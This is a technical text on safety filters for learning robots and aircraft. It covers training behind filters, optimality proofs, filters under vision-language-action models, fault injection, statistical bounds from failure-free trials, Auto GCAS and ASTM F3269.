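If the filter is running during training, the policy can learn how the filtered robot behaves. A policy that gets stuck at the shelf collects no reward for reaching the goal, so training favours one that drives around it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two ways to set this up. The learning algorithm can treat the filter as part of the environment, in which case the policy may still propose unsafe actions, or as part of the policy, which then outputs only safe actions.

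Under the first arrangement, different proposals can have identical results. If the filter limits the speed to 0.6 m/s, commands of 0.7 and 1.0 m/s both move the robot at 0.6 m/s and earn the same reward, so training gives the policy no reason to stop pushing at the limit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward,

α‖u_task − u‖²,

where u_task is the proposed action, u the filtered one and α a weight. The command of 1.0 m/s now costs 0.16α and the command of 0.7 m/s costs 0.01α. They also start each training episode from a state in which the filter can find an acceptable plan, so that no episode begins with an unavoidable failure.

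They tested these changes with a predictive safety filter in simulation and on a small quadrotor. A policy trained without the filter followed its reference path poorly once the filter was running, while one trained with the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly and tracked the path better. Training caused no constraint violations. The filter is proven to prevent them if its model and error bounds are correct, but nothing guarantees that the trained policy will propose only safe actions.

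The policy may therefore come to depend on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't see this as a problem if the filter also runs after training. That view seems too relaxed for a robot whose filter can fail. If the filter's map misses a glass door, a policy that has learned to avoid obstacles might still steer around it, whereas one that has always relied on the filter probably won't.

A restrictive filter can also interfere with learning. *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2025) says that hard safety constraints hinder exploration and lower rewards. Its method lets the learning agent adjust the parameters of the shield's controller. In simulated navigation, the robot reached more goals than with classic shields and collided less often than with methods that learn the constraints during training.

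### When training behind a filter costs nothing

Oh and colleagues prove that the loss of performance is avoidable. Their theorem makes three claims about a policy that learns behind a perfect filter:

- The robot never fails during training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
- If the trained policy is within ε of the best possible result behind the filter, then policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never fails.

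The proof compares two equations. Let q(x, u) be the action the filter sends to the motors when the policy proposes u in state x. Let R be the reward for an action, γ the discount factor and x′ the next state. The best expected total reward behind the filter, J(x), satisfies

J(x) = max over u in U of { R(x, q(x, u)) + γ·E[J(x′)] }.

Since a perfect filter changes only unsafe actions and replaces them with safe ones, q(x, u) runs through exactly the safe actions U_s(x) as u runs through U. The equation becomes

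J(x) = max over u in U_s(x) of { R(x, u) + γ·E[J(x′)] },

which is the equation for the best policy that uses only safe actions. It has a single bounded solution, so the best result is the same in both cases.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and does not change over time. Every episode must start in the viability kernel, the robot's dynamics and the reward must stay the same, and the reward must be bounded. The robot must also keep using the same filter after training.

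With a conservative filter, q(x, u) covers only some of the safe actions. Training then finds the best policy among those the filter permits, which may be much worse than the best safe one. The wall robot with the half-second stopping rule could never exceed 1 m/s, however long it trained behind that filter. An imperfect filter doesn't reduce performance, though, as long as it permits the actions that the best safe policy takes. For example, the 1 m/s limit has no effect on performance if the task never requires a higher speed.

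"Asymptotic" performance is the performance that training approaches in the long run, so the theorem doesn't predict how long training will take. It also doesn't rule out chattering. The policy may keep proposing forbidden actions, and if the reward doesn't penalize jerky motion, the best filtered policy can be jerky.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They learned a fallback policy and a safety value function, then built two filters from them. One filter checked only the learned value. The other simulated the fallback for up to 100 steps and required the car to nearly stop.

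The task policy was trained five times with each filter. The simulating filter allowed no violations in 100,000 steps of the first task or 150,000 of the second. The value filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two comparison methods that had no filter. With either filter, the policy performed at least as well as the comparison methods. On the circle task, the simulating filter gave the best result and the fastest learning, possibly because random exploration at high speed would often hit the wall without it.

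Neither filter was perfect, so these runs don't meet the theorem's main assumption. An approximate filter caused no visible loss of reward on two tasks, but the reward of the best safe policy is unknown. The violation counts also exclude any violations during the fallback's training, which took another two million simulated steps.

### The barrier as a reward, and fading the filter out

A policy that has learned to avoid obstacles by itself would depend less on the filter. Guerrier and colleagues compared three ways of using a barrier in training. The first filtered the policy's actions. The second left them unchanged but penalised the policy, near the obstacle, for differing from the filter's choice. The third applied a weighted average of the policy's and the filter's actions near the obstacle, and reduced the filter's weight to zero over the course of training.

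The robot had to reach a goal in a 1.5 by 1.5 metre arena with one obstacle. It gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for a collision. Collisions did not end the episode, so a robot that stayed in the obstacle for 100 steps could lose 1,000 points. Each method had ten training runs of five million steps.

| Training method | With the filter after training | Without the filter after training |
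|---|---|---|
| No barrier | Fails to reach the goal | Fails to reach the goal and still collides |
| Filter | Reaches the goal | Drives through the obstacle |
| Barrier in the reward | Does not learn the task | Fails to reach the goal and probably collides |
| Filter faded out | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal and mostly avoids the obstacle |

The second row is the clearest evidence that a policy can come to depend on the filter. The network that estimates future reward even gave high values to positions inside the obstacle, because the filter had always kept the robot out and the network never learned what happens there. When the researchers ran the policies on a real four-wheeled robot without the filter, its paths closely matched the simulated ones.

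The barrier reward may have failed largely because, in this set-up, penalties accumulate for as long as the robot stays near or inside the obstacle. Adding a barrier to the reward adds no computation at runtime and needs no filter on the robot, but it only discourages unsafe actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got good results from a similar penalty when they also kept the filter running.

Fading the filter out worked best in this test, but it gives up the safety guarantee during training, because the average of a safe and an unsafe action can be unsafe and by the end the policy acts alone. Even the final policy sometimes entered the obstacle and then recovered. For a real machine, the fading would have to be done in simulation, and the filter would have to be turned back on for deployment. None of the three methods provides any proof about the policy once the filter is off.

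### Filters for large pretrained policies

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Developers usually adapt one to a new task with a few dozen or a few hundred demonstrations, so unfamiliar situations are a particular problem. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work that put barrier filters under such models without changing the models.

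Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, keep the robot on the path that the policy chose and change only its speed. The policy outputs a sequence of actions at a time. Their filter, PACS,

1. turns the sequence into a smooth path
2. adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path
3. computes all the space that the robot and nearby people could occupy until the robot has stopped
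4. lets the robot continue if the two don't conflict, and otherwise carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs still resemble its training data when the robot slows down on its usual path.

In one test, a real robot arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area. It completed the task in 80% of 30 runs with PACS and in 43% with a barrier filter, which often pushed the arm into positions far from those in the demonstrations. Across all the hardware tests, including handing over blocks and feeding a printed face with a fork, the policies succeeded in 79% of runs without a filter and 80% with PACS. Every unfiltered run violated a safety constraint, and no run with PACS did. One of the policies was SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model.

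The same induction used for other stored backup plans proves that PACS always has a verified stop available. The proof assumes known limits on people's speed and acceleration, on measurement errors, and on how far the arm strays from its path. For the sorting task, PACS provides passive safety because the arm must be at rest before any possible contact. For handovers and feeding, it allows contact below a set energy.

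Braking along the path works if the person moves away, but the arm would wait forever in front of a fixed obstacle, a case Römer and colleagues leave to future work. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) instead let the filter push the arm off its path, and they change the training data. They tested two large models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.5 from Nvidia, on a real arm with an obstacle in its way in every run. Each model learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more. The additional 150 were either more ordinary demonstrations, demonstrations with varied paths but no blocking obstacle, or demonstrations of several ways around an obstacle.

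The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm completed the task without a collision.

| Extra demonstrations | Filter | Sponge into basket, π0.5 | Sponge into basket, GR00T | Closing a drawer, π0.5 | Closing a drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Ways around an obstacle | Yes | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

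Without the filter, π0.5 put the sponge in the basket in 30% of runs, always with a collision. The filter prevented the collisions but cut the success rate to 5%. The TurtleBot3 did better when its filter was added only at deployment, probably because its policy had learned to reach random targets from laser distances, so a small detour left it in a situation like those in its training.

Varied demonstrations helped even in smaller numbers. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still reached success rates of 60% and 50% on the sponge task with the two varied sets, compared with 5% with ordinary demonstrations. Obstacle avoidance also carried over between tasks. After training on 100 obstacle demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs.

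Training on better data did not remove the need for the filter. With the filter off, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on ways around an obstacle. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

Huang and colleagues prove that adding demonstrations closer to the situations the filter creates brings the training data as a whole closer to those situations. The proof covers only the data and guarantees neither success nor safety. The barrier condition would guarantee safety if an action that satisfies it always existed, but their optimisation problem leaves out the motors' limits, so it does not ensure that the robot can carry out such an action. The evidence for safety is 20 filtered runs without a collision, which is still compatible with a collision rate as high as about one in seven at 95% confidence.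 Their filter also models only the end of the arm, so it would not stop the elbow from hitting something. *VLPSA* (2026) addresses the robot's full body, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) covers several links of the arm at once.

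## Testing a filter and judging its safety claim

Twenty clean runs can't establish that a filter is safe, so a reviewer should examine both its proof and its behaviour. Mitsch and colleagues explain that testing can reveal bugs but not rule them out, and that a proof covers everything the model can do without showing that the model is realistic. The reviewer can start with the proof, search for states that the filter accepts but that contradict the proof, inject faults, and record how close each run came to failure.

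### Reading the claim

The reviewer first has to find out what stops the filter from approving an action that leaves no safe continuation. The documentation should contain one of the following:

- A terminal safe set, with a controller, a proof that the controller keeps the robot in the set, and a check that every approved plan ends there.
- A barrier function, with a proof that some action within the motors' limits meets the barrier condition in every state where the function is zero or positive.
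- A computed kernel, with the model, the assumed disturbances, and evidence that the values had stopped changing when the calculation ended. If a neural network approximates the kernel, the reviewer also needs a bound on its error.

If a filter only checks safety over a prediction horizon, its safety claim covers at most that horizon, unless the designer has proved that the robot can always reach a safe set within that time.

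The assumptions behind the proof must also fit together. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method for checking this, in which engineers verify each component under stated assumptions and then confirm that other components guarantee those assumptions. For example, the wall robot's monitor may be designed for braking commands that take effect within 0.1 seconds, while the computer and motors guarantee only that they take effect within 0.15 seconds. Each component meets its own specification, but at 4 m/s the robot may travel up to 20 centimetres farther before stopping than the monitor calculates.

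### Searching for accepted states with no escape

If a simplified model has few enough variables, the reviewer can compute its kernel on a grid and compare it with the states the filter accepts. Any accepted state outside the kernel is a counterexample to the safety claim.

For the wall robot at speeds up to 4 m/s and distances up to 5 metres, about 13% of the states that the half-second check accepts lie outside the kernel. Even a small random sample would probably expose the problem. With a 1.5-second horizon, the share is about 0.6%, and 100 random samples have a 57% chance of missing all of these states. But they all lie above 3 m/s and within 25 centimetres of the shortest distance that the filter accepts, so a reviewer who tests high speeds near that edge will find them almost at once.

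Comparing the filter with the kernel tests only the variables in the simplified model. For example, a kernel that includes only distance and speed doesn't show whether the robot tips over when it brakes.

The full model usually has too many variables for a grid, so the reviewer has to search for counterexamples:

1. Run the filter with a task policy that keeps pushing towards obstacles, and save the accepted states just before each intervention.
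2. Restart the simulation from each saved state and record whether the filter keeps the robot safe.
3. From the same states, run a stronger planner offline, with a longer horizon, several starting guesses and minutes of computing time per state.

If the filter fails but the planner finds an escape, the fallback is too weak for the states that the filter accepts. If both fail, there is probably no safe way to continue from that state. The reviewer can then go back through the recording to find the last state from which the planner escapes, where the filter approved an action it should have rejected.

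The planner's failure to find an escape doesn't prove that none exists. The planner can also wrongly identify an escape if its plans don't have to end in a state where the robot can stay safe. For example, if it plans only ten seconds ahead, it could treat the hospital robot's retreat from a faster stretcher as an escape, even though the stretcher would catch the robot later.

### Injecting faults

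The filter and the planner may share a wrong model, so the reviewer also has to introduce faults into parts of the system, first in simulation and then on the robot with soft obstacles. Before each test, the reviewer should note whether the safety claim covers the fault. A single failure refutes the claim if the fault is covered. Otherwise, the failure still shows how far conditions can depart from the claim's assumptions before the robot becomes dangerous.

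| Component | Faults to inject | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy | Full speed towards the nearest obstacle, reversed commands, a frozen output, a policy trained to cause violations | The robot stays safe whatever the policy outputs |
| Solver | One late answer, many late answers in a row, no answer, a plan that violates a constraint | The robot continues with the stored plan or the fallback |
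| Sensors | Missing scans, a frozen scan, a shifted position estimate | The filter detects the fault while it still has room to stop |
| Brakes and motors | Weaker braking, a longer delay, both together | The robot stays safe down to the limits in the claim |

A sensor that keeps sending old data can be more dangerous than one that stops sending data. Suppose the scanner's software resends the same scan for half a second while the robot drives towards the wall at 4 m/s. If that scan shows the wall 5 metres away, the robot is only 3 metres away when the next real scan arrives. It needs 4 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 2 m/s.

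Hobbs and colleagues mention checks for missing "heartbeat" signals and for values outside a reasonable range. A frozen scan can pass both, so the filter also needs to compare the change between successive scans with the distance the wheels have covered.

A fault that is easy to program, such as reversed steering, may not be the most difficult test for the filter. When Jäger and colleagues reversed the task policy's steering, the path in one simulated run happened to bend away from the robot as it recovered, which made the recovery especially difficult. A policy trained to cause violations could learn to wait for such a bend.

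Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose using test results to identify which failures are likely at runtime and to set the runtime layer's thresholds. This is sensible, but if a designer tunes a threshold until the filter passes a set of tests, those tests no longer count as evidence and the reviewer needs new ones.

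### What to log

A record that contains only collisions wastes most of the information in a test. For each run, the reviewer should log

- the steps at which the filter found no acceptable action, and what the robot did next
- the smallest physical margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle
- the number of interventions and the size of each correction
- the time that the fallback was in control
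- deadlocks, in which the robot stayed safe but stopped making progress
- the longest computing time, since an average hides missed deadlines.

The smallest margin in simulation can give early warning that a filter will fail on the real robot. The one-cycle check by Jäger and colleagues passed every idealised simulation, but its margin in the worst run was less than 2 centimetres, and it then failed on the real robot.

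Filters that look equally safe can differ in how long they keep a robot on a backup controller, which matters when the robot has a job to do, such as delivering parcels. When the filter predicted 0.75 seconds ahead, neither of the robot's two backup controllers, used alone, allowed a violation on the tightest circular track. But the average intervention lasted 12.7 seconds with one and 2.8 seconds with the other.

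A filter may intervene rarely because it is permissive, because the task policy is good, or because it misses dangers. Hobbs and colleagues therefore compare how long each filter is in control under the same task policy, which may be deliberately faulty. They also recommend measuring the size of the corrections, the size of the safe set, and whether the filter intervenes only near the set's boundary.

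The acceptable number of needless interventions depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues point out that for lift doors, false alarms matter less than failing to detect a person in the way, because people can usually take the stairs. But a fighter pilot may switch off a system that interrupts a mission without reason.

### Why a good policy makes a poor test

The collision rate of a filtered robot depends on how often the task policy gets into danger and how often the filter then fails:

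collision rate = share of runs that need the filter × share of those in which it fails.

Suppose a well-behaved policy needs the filter in one run out of 50, and the filter fails half the times it is needed. The robot then collides in 1% of runs, so the filter has a 37% chance of passing a test that requires 100 runs without a collision. If an adversarial policy needed the same filter in every run, the robot would have only about one chance in a thousand of completing ten runs without a collision.

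Road tests also rarely produce situations close to a collision, as Zhao and colleagues note. According to a RAND Corporation report they cite, covering all possible scenarios would take tens of billions of miles. Zheng and colleagues similarly point out that good benchmark results for learned components do not establish that the complete system stays within its limits or fails safely in unfamiliar conditions.

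A reviewer judging the filter should count how often the robot needed it. The urban track test by Jäger and colleagues, for example, included only three relevant interventions, all successful. Even if these were independent, three successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a filter that fails in up to 63% of interventions. The same team's tests with injected faults give much better evidence because they produced 70 successful interventions with the 0.75-second prediction.

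### What zero failures can show

The bound for states drawn at random from a learned safe set also works for test runs. If a filter fails in a fraction p of independent trials, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well from about 20 trials upwards.

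| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 100 clean runs, a reviewer still can't rule out a failure rate of one in 34 runs. If each run lasts ten minutes, that rate is for ten minutes of operation, and an eight-hour shift contains 48 such periods. To show by testing alone that the risk of failure during a whole shift is below 1%, the team would need about 300 clean shifts.

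For the aviation threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours, the same rule requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. No test programme can accumulate that many hours, so a claim at this level has to rest mainly on analysis.

A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a team that wants to show a rate below 1% needs about 470 trials instead of 300. The team also has to fix the number of trials in advance, since otherwise it could stop whenever the results look good. If it repairs the filter after a failure, it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different filter.

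The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A hundred runs past the same shelf with the same policy may provide little more evidence than one run. The 4,000 clean simulations by Jäger and colleagues would give an upper bound of 0.075% if they represented the real robot. On that robot, the same check failed in more than half of the interventions, a problem that more simulations with the same equations would not have revealed.

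### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot, is a filter that has been in service for years. When its predicted recovery path meets the terrain map, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it returns control as soon as it determines that the aircraft will clear the terrain.

Its designers had to decide how late it should act. They defined the "time available" as the time left until a recovery would only just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds, dive angles and bank angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing and their anxiety. The designers used these results to choose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. They did not count an automatic recovery that started with less time available as a nuisance, because an alert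 pilot would already have acted. In the dive over Arizona in 2016, the F-16 lost at least 1,350 feet every 1.5 seconds on average.

The requirements rank "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order may seem counter-intuitive but report that it was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Pilots can interrupt a recovery and can choose smaller safety buffers for low-level flying, which reduces their protection.

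The system also must not act in some conditions, including landing, aerial refuelling, very low speed and the failure of a subsystem it depends on. With a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Switching off is reasonable when a pilot can take over, but if only a learned policy would be left in control, a robot should normally stop instead, if stopping is safe.

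The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that Auto GCAS had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots since entering service on the F-16 in 2014. The latest confirmed save at that time was in July 2020. A later count in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The developer Lockheed Martin's page, *Auto GCAS*, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, and more than 600 F-16s equipped with the system.

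*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such deaths.

But the number of saves doesn't give a failure rate, because an event is counted only if the recovery succeeded. The 3/n rule therefore doesn't apply to 12 saves. A reviewer would also need to know how many recoveries came too late, how often the system activated unnecessarily, and how many equipped aircraft hit the ground with the system on.

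The end of the manoeuvre also gives a weaker guarantee than a terminal safe set, because a climb over one ridge may lead towards a higher one. The pilot then has to find a way out, or the system has to act again. A designer who uses the manoeuvre on an uncrewed aircraft would have to add a safe ending, such as a circle that the aircraft can safely fly after the climb.

### What the standards require

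Aviation has a standard for this kind of design. ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out the components of a runtime assurance system and requirements for determining its safe boundaries and coverage. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual process of showing during development that a function is trustworthy. ASTM intends it for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, which would include most learned policies.

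ASTM requires runtime assurance components, which in a safety filter include the monitor and the backup, to meet design assurance requirements. This moves the burden of proof to the filter. If the monitor or backup contains a neural network, that network is part of the trusted layer and presumably must meet these requirements, even though the task policy is exempt. A small verified backup is therefore much easier to fit into this scheme than a learned one.

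The standard's earlier title covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 title refers to aircraft systems in general. In the paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, discuss the reasons for the revision.

Zhao and colleagues describe two safety standards for cars. ISO 26262 covers risks from known component failures, such as a dead laser scanner. ISO 21448 covers situations that are unsafe even though nothing has broken, such as when a working scanner cannot detect a glass door. Under it, designers should minimise both the known and the unknown situations of this kind. Both standards apply to the vehicle's functions in general, so the designer still has to work out what they imply for the monitor and the backup.

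Zhao and colleagues also report that if an automated car asks its driver to take over and the driver doesn't respond, a fallback manoeuvre such as braking to a stop with the hazard lights on can partly free the automated system from liability.

The builder of a warehouse robot can use the aviation scheme by verifying the monitor and the backup but not the policy. Complying with an aircraft standard would not certify the robot, but a reviewer would know to check the monitor and the backup first.

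### A checklist for sorting claims

If the documentation doesn't state the failures, the starting states, the disturbances and the operating conditions, the reviewer should send it back. Otherwise, the reviewer should place the claim in the highest table row for which the evidence is complete.

| Type of claim | Evidence it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| All-time | A proven terminal safe set, a valid barrier or a converged kernel; a proof that the filter always has an acceptable action or a stored plan; tests that support the assumptions about brakes, delays, sensors and surroundings | One accepted state with no safe continuation, or one failure under the stated conditions |
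| Finite-horizon | A correct prediction up to step H for every allowed disturbance, or with a stated probability | A failure before step H that the claim excludes; any use of the claim for a longer mission |
| Empirical | The number of independent trials, the number of times the robot needed the filter, every failure, and the task policies and faults used | A changed robot, filter or environment; a task policy that gets into danger in ways the tests did not include |
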